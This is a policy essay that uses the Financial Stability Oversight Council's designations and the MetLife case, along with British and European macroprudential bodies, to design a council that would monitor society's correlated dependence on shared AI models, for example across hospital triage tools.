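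FSOC started slowly. In 2012 the Systemic Risk Council, a private group of former officials and financial and legal experts, complained about its lack of progress and said that complacency had made reform seem less urgent. FSOC designated its first two companies in July 2013, three years after Congress created it. It has designated only four companies in this way, and the Congressional Research Service records what became of them:

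| Company | Business | Designated | Designation ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | Insurance | July 2013 | September 2017 | FSOC vote |
| GE Capital | Lending | July 2013 | June 2016 | FSOC vote |
| Prudential Financial | Insurance | September 2013 | October 2018 | FSOC vote |
| MetLife | Insurance | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling |

In July 2013, FSOC told the insurer MetLife that it was considering it for designation. MetLife sent in more than 21,000 pages of material and met FSOC's staff 12 times, but FSOC voted 9–1 to designate it. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, cancelled the designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016).

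Collyer mainly objected that FSOC had ignored its own guidance. In 2012, FSOC had said it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial trouble and how much damage that trouble would do to everyone else. When it assessed MetLife, it assumed the company was in trouble and considered only the damage. An agency may change its approach if it admits the change and gives good reasons, but FSOC insisted that it had changed nothing.

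The guidance also required a threat to be severe enough to significantly damage the economy. FSOC added up how much other firms had at stake, including $30.6 billion in one type of security, but never estimated how much they would lose. Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction". FSOC also refused to subtract $48.7 billion for collateral, the assets that would protect MetLife's creditors if it couldn't pay.

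Finally, FSOC had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. Collyer held that this was unreasonable, relying on a 2015 Supreme Court decision that the Environmental Protection Agency should have considered costs before regulating power plants.

Collyer didn't find that MetLife was safe, and she rejected its argument that its foreign business made it ineligible for designation. A dependence council could lose a similar case if it designated the triage supplier just because 100 hospitals used its tool. It would do better to estimate how many patients would wait longer if the tool failed, how many of them would come to harm, and what extra supervision would cost.

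FSOC appealed, but the first Trump administration dropped the case. By then FSOC had released GE Capital, a decision that is easy to defend because the company had sold $272 billion of assets and cut its short-term funding by 86%. Prudential's release is harder to defend, because its total assets had grown since its designation. FSOC published a 66-page explanation, but the Congressional Research Service found that much of the evidence either weighed against the release or was blacked out.

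### Guidance that changes with the president

In 2019, under President Trump, FSOC changed its guidance to make designation a last resort. It would first try to get regulators to deal with a risky activity wherever it occurred, and would designate a company only if that didn't work. It would also have to weigh costs against benefits and assess how likely the company was to get into trouble. In 2023, under President Biden, FSOC dropped all these requirements.

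In March 2026, under Trump again, FSOC voted unanimously to propose bringing them back. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Proposes Changes to Nonbank SIFI Designation Guidance* (2026) describes two additions. Before beginning a full review, FSOC would identify steps that a company or its regulators could take to address the risk, and would expect them to take those steps within 180 days. It would also have to consider how a designation might affect economic growth.

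The proposed guidance doesn't appear to be final. In July, FSOC was still working to finalize it, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) mentions votes at the September meeting on the budget and the minutes, but none on the guidance. No final version had appeared by early December.

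If FSOC adopts the proposal, later members will find it hard to undo quickly. In 2023 FSOC put its methods for judging risk in a separate document, which left it free to depart from them. The proposal would put the methods in an appendix to FSOC's regulations, which FSOC can't change without public notice and comment. Until a future FSOC had completed that process, a company could sue it for ignoring the stricter tests, much as MetLife did.

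### Capture or honest disagreement?

Business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, asked the Treasury Secretary in the summer of 2025 to repeal the 2023 guidance, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. Less than a year later, FSOC proposed to do so. But officials who already agreed with the business groups would have done the same without being asked. Other events are similarly ambiguous:

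| What happened | Why it might be capture | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| FSOC never designated an asset manager | The industry and the Securities and Exchange Commission reportedly fought off the idea | Asset managers mostly invest other people's money, so they may fail less dangerously than banks |
| FSOC released Prudential | The company had grown, and the public couldn't see much of the evidence | Size is only one of the factors that the law lists |
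| The government dropped the MetLife appeal | A new administration gave an insurer what it wanted | The government had already lost once and preferred to regulate activities |
| FSOC proposed stricter tests in 2026 | Business groups had asked for the change | FSOC had adopted similar tests during the same president's first term |

Critics of the 2026 proposal also lobbied. Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, written with two other campaign groups, argues that the proposal would make risky firms harder to designate. Since both sides lobby, lobbying alone is weak evidence of capture.

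A change of party doesn't explain everything either. FSOC made designation easier in November 2023 but then designated no companies. In *Do We Need the Financial Stability Oversight Council?*, Petrou (2024) repeated a council member's description of FSOC as a "book report club". Lack of time may be one reason it made no designations. FSOC had about 14 months before the next president took office, and MetLife's designation had taken 17 months from the first notice to the final vote.

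FSOC's designations committee had also stopped meeting. It was supposed to meet every quarter, but the Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) found that it didn't meet between December 2019 and July 2024. FSOC explained that it had not selected any company for designation. The auditors accepted that other committees were monitoring risks, and suggested changing the rule about meetings.

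The Congressional Research Service raises the more troubling possibility that designation had become politically untenable. Only four companies had been designated, so each could complain of unfair treatment, and the Federal Reserve never finished the special rules it was supposed to apply to them. Officials who expected another long fight with a rich company might decide not to start one, even if nobody had bribed, hired or persuaded them.

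FSOC's other designations went much better. In 2012 it designated eight organisations that process payments and trades, and all eight were still designated in late 2025, after several changes of president. They kept their existing regulators, faced new requirements similar to the old ones, and gained access to Federal Reserve services. A dependence council could copy this approach by preparing the rules first and then designating the main AI suppliers together.

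So the evidence that industry captured FSOC is suggestive at best. The evidence of political control is much stronger.

### Which half would politicians interfere with?

FSOC's treatment of climate change has changed with the party in power. Steven Mnuchin, Trump's first Treasury Secretary, reportedly didn't consider it part of FSOC's job. Under Janet Yellen, Biden's Treasury Secretary, FSOC published a report on climate change and set up two committees. In September 2025, under Scott Bessent, FSOC disbanded both. But it has consistently warned about cybersecurity under both parties.

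Politicians could accept one half of a dependence council's work and oppose the other. Few would object to a study of whether hospitals can cope with an outage, which resembles work on cybersecurity. A report that workers and voters were losing influence would be more contentious, like work on climate change, because it could support higher taxes on AI companies or limits on what they sell. A new government could keep the outage work but quietly close the office that studied human influence.

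It could also give the office a new purpose. In December 2025 Bessent said FSOC was treating economic growth and economic security as the foundations of financial stability, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Oversight Council meets, prioritizes reducing burdens and technological risks* (2025). Under the 2026 proposal, FSOC would consider whether regulations hold back growth and so threaten stability. There is a reasonable argument for this, since banks tend to suffer when the economy is weak. But a minister could make a similar argument to a dependence council, telling it that the real danger was adopting AI too slowly.

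People who disagree about regulation agree that political influence is a weakness of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC). R Street Institute's *FSOC is too political to be taken seriously* says a politicised process is the expected result of putting agency heads in a committee under the Treasury Secretary. The Center for American Progress, which wants stricter regulation, says FSOC needs a design that can withstand a deregulatory administration. Saguato (2022), in *Rethinking the Financial Stability Oversight Council*, also says flaws in FSOC's structure have weakened it.

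### Could Congress make an AI commission independent?

In September 2026, Cass Sunstein, a law professor, proposed a five-member AI commission. It would deliberate more than a single agency head would and bring more points of view to the top of the agency. It could investigate companies, require regular reports, make rules, fine companies and issue emergency orders. Sunstein also sees a good argument for making the commission independent, to reduce political pressure.

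In the United States, independence usually means that the president can remove members only "for cause", such as misconduct. Sunstein thinks Congress probably can no longer give the commission that protection, because the Supreme Court has largely rejected independent agencies, except for the Federal Reserve. A president could publicly promise to respect the members' independence, but nobody could enforce the promise.

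Having several members wouldn't be enough to protect the council from political control. The Financial Stability Oversight Council has ten votes, but the Treasury Secretary usually sets its agenda and can veto a designation, and the president chooses the heads of the financial regulators. A five-member commission could come under similar control if one president appointed every member and could dismiss anyone who objected.

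Congress might have more freedom in designing a council that only monitors and reports. It could put the council inside the legislature, as it did with its own auditors, who can audit FSOC. The president then couldn't dismiss the council's head for publishing bad news, though Congress could still cut the council's budget. A council inside the legislature would probably have to leave rules and penalties to other agencies.

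Politicians in countries with different constitutions may still control the important decisions. In Britain, the Treasury decides which suppliers to designate as critical and when to end a designation, as Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) explains. Even independent regulators could therefore have no authority over an AI company that ministers did not want to upset.

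### Who pays, and who sits on the board?

Demis Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body. Writing about it for the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy compared companies paying for their own evaluations to credit ratings before the 2008 crisis. Bond issuers paid agencies to rate their bonds, which gave the agencies a reason to please their customers and undermined public trust when the crisis came.

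A majority of public members may not prevent capture. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn of "composition drift", in which the public members' conflicts of interest change and gradually shift the board's priorities. Suppose a council has six public members and five from AI companies. If one public member starts hoping for a job at an AI lab, the companies may have a majority on questions that matter to that lab, even though the published list of members hasn't changed.

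One proposal is to keep AI companies' money separate from the judgements. Only neutral funders would pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies would pay for shared testing equipment, while organisations with a record of public service would do the evaluations. Multiyear agreements would tie the companies' money to access to their models, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either.

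Companies are usually given a seat for their access to information. Bremmer and Suleyman include technology companies on their proposed Geotechnology Stability Board because governments know too little about AI to regulate it alone. But a company included for its knowledge can decide what the other members find out. If the board asked which hospitals used a faulty model, the model's supplier would know and would have a strong reason to delay answering.

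A council can get information from companies without giving them a seat. MetLife had no vote on FSOC but supplied it with 21,000 pages, and FSOC can also use its research office to make companies hand over data. However, MetLife was arguing its own case, and one person reading 100 pages a day would need 210 working days to finish what it sent. A dependence council should therefore be able to demand short answers to specific questions, and have enough staff to check them.

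### Rules that only big companies can afford

If every company that sells AI to hospitals had to spend £500,000 a year on audits and reports, that would be 0.05% of sales for a company with sales of £1 billion and 25% for one with sales of £2 million. The smaller company would probably leave the market or sell itself to a bigger one. More hospitals would then share a supplier, which would increase the correlated reliance that the rule was meant to reduce.

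We can't tell from FSOC's history how likely this is, because its designations singled out large companies. They drew the opposite complaint, that competitors without a designation could offer the same products without the extra costs. But a council that required reports from every AI supplier, whatever its size, would create the problem in the example.

British regulators now have to decide how to charge for overseeing critical suppliers. In November 2026 they asked for views on the fees, including what to base them on, and for data on suppliers' income from the regulated services. A fee of 0.05% of sales would cost the large company in the example £500,000 and the small one £1,000. Audit preparation wouldn't shrink in proportion to sales, so a council could use some of the large companies' fees to test small suppliers' products for them.

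It would be better to base the requirements on how many essential services would suffer if a supplier failed than to exempt all small companies. An exemption would be simpler, but a small company might supply every hospital. Hospitals could also do most of the basic reporting.

### Would the usual safeguards work?

Reformers often propose cooling-off periods, in-house experts, guaranteed funding and published dissents. FSOC has had versions of the last three, with mixed results.

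**Cooling-off periods** make officials wait before they can work for companies they have overseen. A two-year wait might stop a council member from going easy on an AI lab in the hope of a job there. But the major reversals at FSOC followed a court ruling and changes of president, which waiting periods would not have prevented. Waiting periods could also deter the few people who know how to test AI. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose combining conflict-of-interest rules with stable careers and scholarships in return for public service, so that evaluators have less reason to leave.

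**In-house experts** would make a council less dependent on what companies tell it, but they can't protect it from politicians who leave their jobs vacant. FSOC has the Office of Financial Research, which collects data and studies risks. Its director has a six-year term to provide continuity between presidents, but by late 2025 no director had served a full term and the office had been without a permanent one since 2022. Treasury also planned to cut the office's staff from 196 to 72 in one year. FSOC also has a voting seat for an independent insurance expert, but the published attendance lists for its July and September 2026 meetings include neither that expert nor a director of the research office.

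**A levy set by statute** worked better, though only against some threats. Large banks have to pay for FSOC and its research office, so they can't take their money elsewhere as a bond issuer could with a rating agency. The levy also keeps both bodies out of Congress's annual budget negotiations. In May 2025 the House voted to cap the levy at a level that would have forced deep cuts, but the final law left out the cap. However, the statute doesn't set the amount of the levy. The research office's director sets its budget in consultation with the Treasury Secretary, so the administration could plan the staff cuts without Congress. The law creating a dependence council should set a minimum budget and number of staff.

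**Public dissent** has been part of FSOC's design from the start. Every year, each voting member must either confirm that the government and the private sector are taking all reasonable steps to protect financial stability, or state what else they should do. Some members have published dissents about individual companies. Otherwise, the Congressional Research Service found little open disagreement, which could mean that members cooperate well or that presidents appoint people who agree with them. In March 2026, members voted unanimously to reverse a policy less than three years old, which points to the second explanation.

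A right to dissent therefore does little unless some council members are likely to use it. The government could appoint some members, and opposition parties, the national statistics office and bodies representing patients and workers could choose the rest. Any two members should be able to order a study and publish it with the data, leaving out only what would help an attacker or reveal a genuine trade secret. The majority could still refuse to designate the triage supplier, but it couldn't stop dissenting members from telling hospitals why they disagreed.

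## What the council could do once it found a problem

A council could tell hospitals that they all rely on one triage model, but that wouldn't oblige them to act. Critics can therefore object that a council would only describe a decline. To do more, it would need powers or instruments that change what firms, agencies or users do. The Bank of England had very few of these before the 2008 financial crisis, and Parliament gave it more afterwards.

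### What the Bank of England could do in 2006

In 2006 the Treasury, the Financial Services Authority and the Bank of England shared responsibility for financial stability in the UK, and the Bank contributed mainly by publishing warnings. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2006), published that July, listed six weaknesses, including the low price of risk, heavy household debt and the growing importance of a few large financial firms. Another, which would fit into a report on AI almost unchanged, was that banks depended on shared payment systems and some might not have understood or tested the backup plans.

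The Bank also saw why its warnings might not work. Many people in the markets seemed to think that some assets were overpriced. But a bank that acted on this view while its rivals didn't could lose profits and market share, so banks went on taking risks.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (April 2007) gave more specific warnings. It warned that lenders that sold their loans to investors had less reason to check the borrowers, that investors might trust credit ratings too much, and that buyers could suddenly disappear from the market. American mortgages for people with weak credit histories already showed some of these problems. By that summer, the markets that banks around the world used to fund mortgages had largely closed (Tucker, Hall and Pattani, *Macroprudential policy at the Bank of England*, 2013).

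In a June 2009 speech, the governor of the Bank of England complained that the Bank could pursue financial stability only by speaking out or by using a new power to wind up failing banks (King, 2009). He compared the Bank to a church whose congregation "attends weddings and burials but ignores the sermons in between". He said warnings were unlikely to work when people would have to give up something that seemed highly profitable.

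But the Bank's warnings had been mild. In April 2007 it still called the UK financial system "highly resilient". The year before, its staff had estimated that even in an extreme scenario, any one of the six weaknesses would cost the major banks no more than about a year's profits. Their method captured loan losses better than cash shortages, and the banks ran short of cash first. The Bank underestimated the danger, so even if it had been able to raise capital requirements in 2006, it might well have left them alone.

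### The powers Parliament added

Under a law passed in 2012, Parliament created the Financial Policy Committee at the Bank. In 2013 its ten voting members were five Bank executives, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority and four outsiders. It has three main ways to act on a warning, each of which a dependence council could copy:

| Power | Who receives it | What they must do | Possible use by a council |
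|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | The two main financial regulators | Carry it out | Have the health regulator hold drills with the AI off |
| "Comply or explain" recommendation | The same regulators | Act as soon as practical, or give reasons for refusing | Ask the health regulator to limit reliance on any one model |
| Ordinary recommendation | The Treasury, industry bodies and others | Nothing | Ask an AI developer to release updates in stages |

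The *Bank of England Act 1998* (1998), as amended, gives the committee its power of direction. But as HM Treasury (2013) explained, the committee can direct only measures that the government has specified in an order. Parliament has to approve these orders. At first the committee could direct only how much capital banks held against particular types of lending, such as mortgages, but it can ask the Treasury for further powers.

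This would suit a council well. Legislators could decide in advance what it may order, and it could act quickly within those limits.

The committee also can't single out one firm in its recommendations to the regulators, a restriction that would suit the council less well. Under it, the council couldn't ask the health regulator to act against a named triage supplier. It could still recommend a rule for any model that serves more than 40% of emergency departments, even if only one model did.

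The committee still needs to issue warnings, even with its new powers. In July 2026 it reported a substantial increase in borrowing to invest in shares, according to A&O Shearman's *BoE's Financial Policy Committee publishes July 2026 financial stability report* (2026). It had also begun to examine the financial risks of the transition to AI.

### How often do governments "act or explain"?

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) cannot order anyone to act. Its handbook on compliance explains that it can adopt only "soft law", under which those who receive a recommendation must either act on it or justify not doing so (ESRB, 2016).

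Recipients of the ESRB's recommendations usually comply, by its own count. In July 2024 it rated every recipient of its advice on one type of bank capital as fully or largely compliant, according to A&O Shearman's *European Systemic Risk Board Assessment of Implementation of its Recommendation* (2024). Compliance was more mixed on housing, where the ESRB (2022) rated one of the six countries that received recommendations in 2019 as fully compliant, three as largely compliant and two as partially compliant.

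These ratings don't show how often the advice changed anything, because the ESRB gives one point for full compliance and also one point for doing nothing with a good explanation. The ESRB's *Compliance report of Country-specific Recommendations of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2024) describes, for example, how the ESRB recommended that Germany limit the size of mortgages relative to the value of the home, and German authorities instead publicly urged lenders to be careful. They pointed out that the average new mortgage had fallen from 83% of the home's value in 2019 to 73% in late 2022, mainly because higher interest rates led banks to demand larger down payments and borrowers to provide them.

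The assessors accepted this explanation, although they thought a public appeal was unlikely to work as well as a limit, and the figures came from a single mortgage broker. Germany's overall rating, which also covered other measures, was "fully compliant".

Even real compliance may not remove the danger. Luxembourg had the top rating in 2022, but its housing risks had persisted despite the measures it took. The Netherlands and Sweden first received warnings in 2016, and in February 2024 the ESRB (2024) still judged their policies only partially sufficient.

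A council that used "act or explain" should publish separately how many recipients acted, how many explained why they had not, and whether the risk fell. If 60 hospitals bought a backup and 40 gave good reasons for not buying one, an ESRB-style score would be 100%, but 40 hospitals would still have no backup.

### Six levers

**A second supplier.** A health regulator could make every hospital keep a contract with a second supplier of triage tools. It could also require suppliers to store settings and records in a common format, so that hospitals could move them from one tool to another. Each hospital would pay for a tool it rarely used and train its staff on two systems. A second contract would protect hospitals from most outages, unless both tools ran on the same model or the second supplier had promised the same spare capacity to all its customers. It would protect them much less from wrong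 answers, because models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

**Limits on reliance.** Mendonca and Baily would limit how much each financial firm depends on one AI provider. An emergency department normally uses one triage tool, so a limit for hospitals would have to apply across the country rather than to each hospital. A competition authority or health regulator could, for example, bar any model from serving more than 40 of the 100 hospitals.

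The other 60 would have to use something else, which might be worse. Suppose each hospital sees 200 patients a day, and the best tool misjudges 1% of them while the next best misjudges 1.5%. The limit would then cause this many extra mistakes every day:

$$60 \times 200 \times (0.015 - 0.010) = 60$$

Limiting the best tool to 40 hospitals would be hard to justify unless the alternatives were nearly as good or a mass failure would be catastrophic. Somebody would also have to decide which hospitals could keep it.

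Hospital inspectors could order **drills with the AI switched off for nurses**, which would be fairly cheap. If each of the 100 hospitals brought in four extra nurses for a four-hour drill every month, the extra work would come to 19,200 hours a year, or about £580,000 at £30 an hour. To protect patients, a supervising doctor could still see the AI's output and step in if a nurse missed something serious. The drills would measure dependence and also reduce it, since the nurses would get practice. The inspector should choose the day, because hospitals could otherwise make their drills too easy.

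**Plans for a provider's failure.** In 2009 King suggested that every bank should write a plan for its own orderly closure, partly because officials had lacked such information when banks got into trouble. Mehta adapts the idea to shutting down dangerous models. If an AI provider went bankrupt, however, its customers would need the model to keep running. The provider would have to decide in advance who would operate the servers, which customers would be served first and where the money for the first few months would come from. A regulator would need authority over the provider to require this, as British regulators have over critical third parties. The provider would also have to set money aside.

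*The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a US law proposed by the think tank New Consensus, would go further. It would turn AI providers into public research utilities if they failed and were important to the whole system. Levies on the industry would fund this, and the government would buy only physical assets and proven intellectual property, without paying extra for hopes of future growth. This could keep essential services running without rescuing speculators. But if investment in AI collapsed, the companies paying the levy would be in trouble too, so the government would have to collect enough money years earlier. The plan is also meant to keep models running, so it wouldn't help if a model was dangerous and had to be shut down.

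**Public procurement rules.** A health ministry could refuse to pay for triage software unless the supplier disclosed which AI model it uses and the hospital had tested a fallback. Ministries can often set such conditions without a new law, though suppliers may charge more or decline to bid. The rules would apply only to public buyers and mostly to new contracts. Ministries can also create dependence on one tool, since the cheapest deal may be a single national contract.

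**Minimum human participation.** Moon and Boudreaux suggest requiring a minimum human presence in the groups that can settle high-stakes decisions, such as those in democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. Legislatures would probably have to set these minimums, and organisations would spend more on salaries and make decisions more slowly.

The wording of a rule to keep people in control would matter a great deal. Suppose a welfare board has five members and needs four votes to approve anything. If three members are AI systems, they can't approve a policy without a person's vote, but the two people can't approve one by themselves either. This board would satisfy a rule that every approval include a person's vote, but a rule that people be able to approve policies alone would limit it to one AI member.

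| AI members | Can AI decide alone? | Can people decide alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 or 3 | No | No |
| 4 or 5 | Yes | No |

In the middle row, people can block a change but can't make one. That protects them from new policies they dislike, but not from a bad policy already in force. A minimum that required only human presence would allow this arrangement. It also wouldn't ensure that board members had time to think, which was the problem at the insurer whose reviewers approved a claim every 14.4 seconds.

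The six levers would help with different problems:

| Lever | Outages | Shared mistakes | Loss of human influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second supplier | Large help | Small help | None |
| Limits on reliance | Fewer hospitals fail together | Small help, since models err alike | None |
| Drills with the AI off | Large help | Some, if staff learn to spot errors | Preserve skills |
| Plans for a provider's failure | Help with bankruptcy | None | None |
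| Procurement rules | Large help in public services | Some, if they require testing | Some, if they require human decisions |
| Minimum human participation | Little | Some, if people have time to check | Protects particular decisions |

### A month with one shared model

Suppose three companies supply triage software to 75 of the 100 hospitals, and the council discovers that all three built it on the same AI model. The council can make hospitals and suppliers answer questions, and it can direct the health regulator to collect fallback plans and hold drills. Beyond that, it can only make recommendations and publish reports, and it has no authority to change the model.

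It might spend the first month like this:

| When | What it orders | What it requests | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–3 | Suppliers confirm which version each hospital uses | The health ministry prepares for an outage | Nothing |
| Days 4–7 | The regulator collects every hospital's fallback plan | Suppliers and the developer release updates in stages | Nothing |
| Weeks 2–4 | The regulator holds drills at five hospitals each working day | The ministry sends staff to hospitals that fail | Nothing, unless the model fails or the news leaks |
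| Day 30 | A second drill for hospitals that failed | The regulator limits new purchases of any model above 40%, or explains why not | How many hospitals share the model, overall drill results and what is still unknown |

The council shouldn't ask all 75 hospitals to switch the model off on the first day. That would cause the mass outage the council wanted to prevent, before anyone knew which hospitals could cope. If the model proved to have a dangerous flaw, the health regulator might have to stop hospitals from using it anyway, but the shutdown would do less harm if the regulator knew where to send nurses first.

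Staged updates would probably be the cheapest improvement. If the developer sent each update to five hospitals a day before the rest, a fault that appeared within that day would affect five hospitals instead of 75. The council could only ask for this, but the developer would have good reason to agree, since it would otherwise risk a failure across most of the country. Urgent security fixes might not be able to wait.

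Drills at 75 hospitals, five a day, would take 15 working days. If ten hospitals couldn't do triage safely by hand, extra nurses could work there while the hospitals retrained their own staff. The council shouldn't publish the hospitals' names until they had a fallback, because an attacker could use the list to choose targets.

The ministry could also arrange for help to start automatically. In *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) want central banks to prepare emergency lending that begins when market indicators cross a set threshold. They expect AI to shrink some crises from days to minutes, which would leave officials no time to meet. A similar system for hospitals might send standby nurses as soon as five emergency departments lost their triage tools within ten minutes.

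Automatic help would also spare managers from having to ask. The Independent reported that after the British bank Northern Rock got into trouble in 2007, the Bank of England wanted to reduce the "stigma" for banks that came to it for help. A hospital manager might delay asking for help because of a similar stigma.

At the end of the month, 75 hospitals would still depend on the same model. If their contracts lasted five years and ended at regular intervals, 15 hospitals would choose again each year. Even if all of them chose a different model, the number would take more than two years to fall from 75 to 40. So in the short run, the council could do much more to prepare hospitals for a failure than to reduce the number that depend on the same model.

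With only the ESRB's powers, the council could have made the same discovery but would have had to ask the health regulator for the drills. A willing regulator might have started them just as quickly, but a reluctant one could have sent a written explanation instead, and the ten unprepared hospitals might have gone unnoticed.

### Why human influence has fewer levers

The drills would help some nurses keep their skills, but the council could do little for a clerk whose employer no longer needed people. A rule about who makes a decision may not give workers any more bargaining power. Taxes and labour law might do more, but a legislature would be unlikely to give a council control over them.

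Competition makes the problem harder. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that people can't effectively supervise AI that works at machine speed, and that firms in highly competitive markets gain by taking people out of the process. Their 2025 paper, *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, models how this can benefit each firm while harming the market.

In the model, a shock hits the market and each trader decides whether to stay or run, for example by selling its assets. The market's strength is the share of traders that can run without causing a crisis. A crisis happens when that strength is below this threshold:

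$$\theta^{*} = \frac{c}{b}\left[(1-\mu)p + \mu\right]$$

Here *c* is the cost of staying, and *b* is what a trader that stays receives if there is no crisis, before subtracting *c*. *μ* is the share of traders that are AI systems. An AI trader that runs always gets out in time, while a human trader that runs does so with probability *p*.

Suppose *c* is half of *b*, and a human trader has a 60% chance of getting out. The threshold is then 0.30 if every trader is human, 0.40 if half are AI and 0.50 if all are. A market with a strength of 0.45 would survive the shock in the first two cases and collapse in the last. But switching to AI would raise a firm's own chance of getting out from 60% to 100%. One firm that kept human traders for the good of the market would hardly make it safer, and would be more likely to get stuck in a crisis.

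A rule for every firm could solve this inside one country, but trading can move abroad. Other work is harder to move. A patient with chest pain needs a nearby emergency department, and courts and welfare offices have no foreign competitors, so a government could set minimums for human participation in these services without losing the work. The armed forces can't move abroad either, but they face the strongest competition, because a country that waits for human approval may fear that an enemy will act faster without it.

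Some private services fall in between. The insurer with five reviewers would need 100 more to read its 10,000 daily claims properly. At £30,000 each, they would cost £3 million a year, or about £1.20 per claim over 250 working days. If the rule applied only to claims offices in the country, the insurer might move its office abroad. If it applied to every policy sold there, foreign insurers would have to pay for reviewers too, and the extra £1.20 might not matter much to customers. Regulators would still need a way to check the foreign offices. The rule also wouldn't protect exporters, because their customers could buy from countries without the rule.

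The council's founding law could also rule out the strongest measures. The Financial Policy Committee is barred from taking action that it thinks would significantly damage finance's ability to contribute to economic growth. The purpose is reasonable, but a similar clause covering the whole economy could stop the council from protecting human influence. Keeping people in jobs that AI could do more cheaply would usually slow growth, and gradual disempowerment could happen during a boom. Legislators who wanted the council to protect human influence would have to say how much growth they were willing to give up for it.

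### Is publication enough?

Supporters can reply that a council may not need many formal powers. After reading that 75 hospitals shared a model, a hospital board might buy a backup. An insurer might charge a hospital more if it had never tested its fallback, and a legislator might introduce a bill. Tucker and colleagues accept that a warning is sometimes enough to make private firms reduce a risk, but add that the crisis showed a warning isn't always enough.

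Germany and Austria offer some evidence for this reply. Both announced new measures after the ESRB, which could not force them to act, sent them housing recommendations in December 2021. Germany made its banks hold more capital, including an extra buffer for home loans, which kept about €23.9 billion in the banking system to absorb losses. Germany might have done this anyway, but the ESRB did get much of what it asked for.

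The evidence from Britain is more mixed. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee concluded that the authorities were failing to keep up with the dangers of AI in finance, Claims Journal reported. The committee wanted regulators to test how the financial system would cope with a shock caused by AI, and to bring major AI firms under oversight by the end of the year, according to *BOE, FCA must stress-test AI risks to financial system, lawmakers say* (Gerace, 2026). By early December the Treasury had designated the big cloud providers but no specialist AI developer. The law and rules for designation existed before the committee's report, so the report may have sped up the work without changing its direction.

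Publishing a problem is most likely to prompt action when an organisation can benefit by acting alone. A hospital that tests a fallback is safer whatever other hospitals do. But a hospital that gives up the most popular triage tool for a slightly worse one mainly helps its neighbours, which can send it patients if the popular tool fails. Banks were in a similar position in 2006. They could have made the financial system safer by taking fewer risks, but they would have lost business to their rivals. A firm that keeps people in charge of decisions may also lose business this way.

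Insurers could change that by making the hospital pay for some of the danger it creates. An insurer that covered all 75 hospitals would have reason to worry about their reliance on one model, since a single failure could lead to 75 claims at once. But it would need records of past failures to set a fair price, and a council would only be starting to collect them. The insurer might also exclude AI failures from its policies, which would warn hospitals about the risk but leave them to pay for any losses.

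For problems that nobody can profitably solve alone, the council would need a way to get its published recommendations made into law. The legislature could require ministers to answer each recommendation within six months. If a year passed without action or a good explanation, the legislature would have to vote on adding the recommendation to the list of measures the council may order. A government with a majority could still defeat the proposal, but it couldn't leave the report unanswered.
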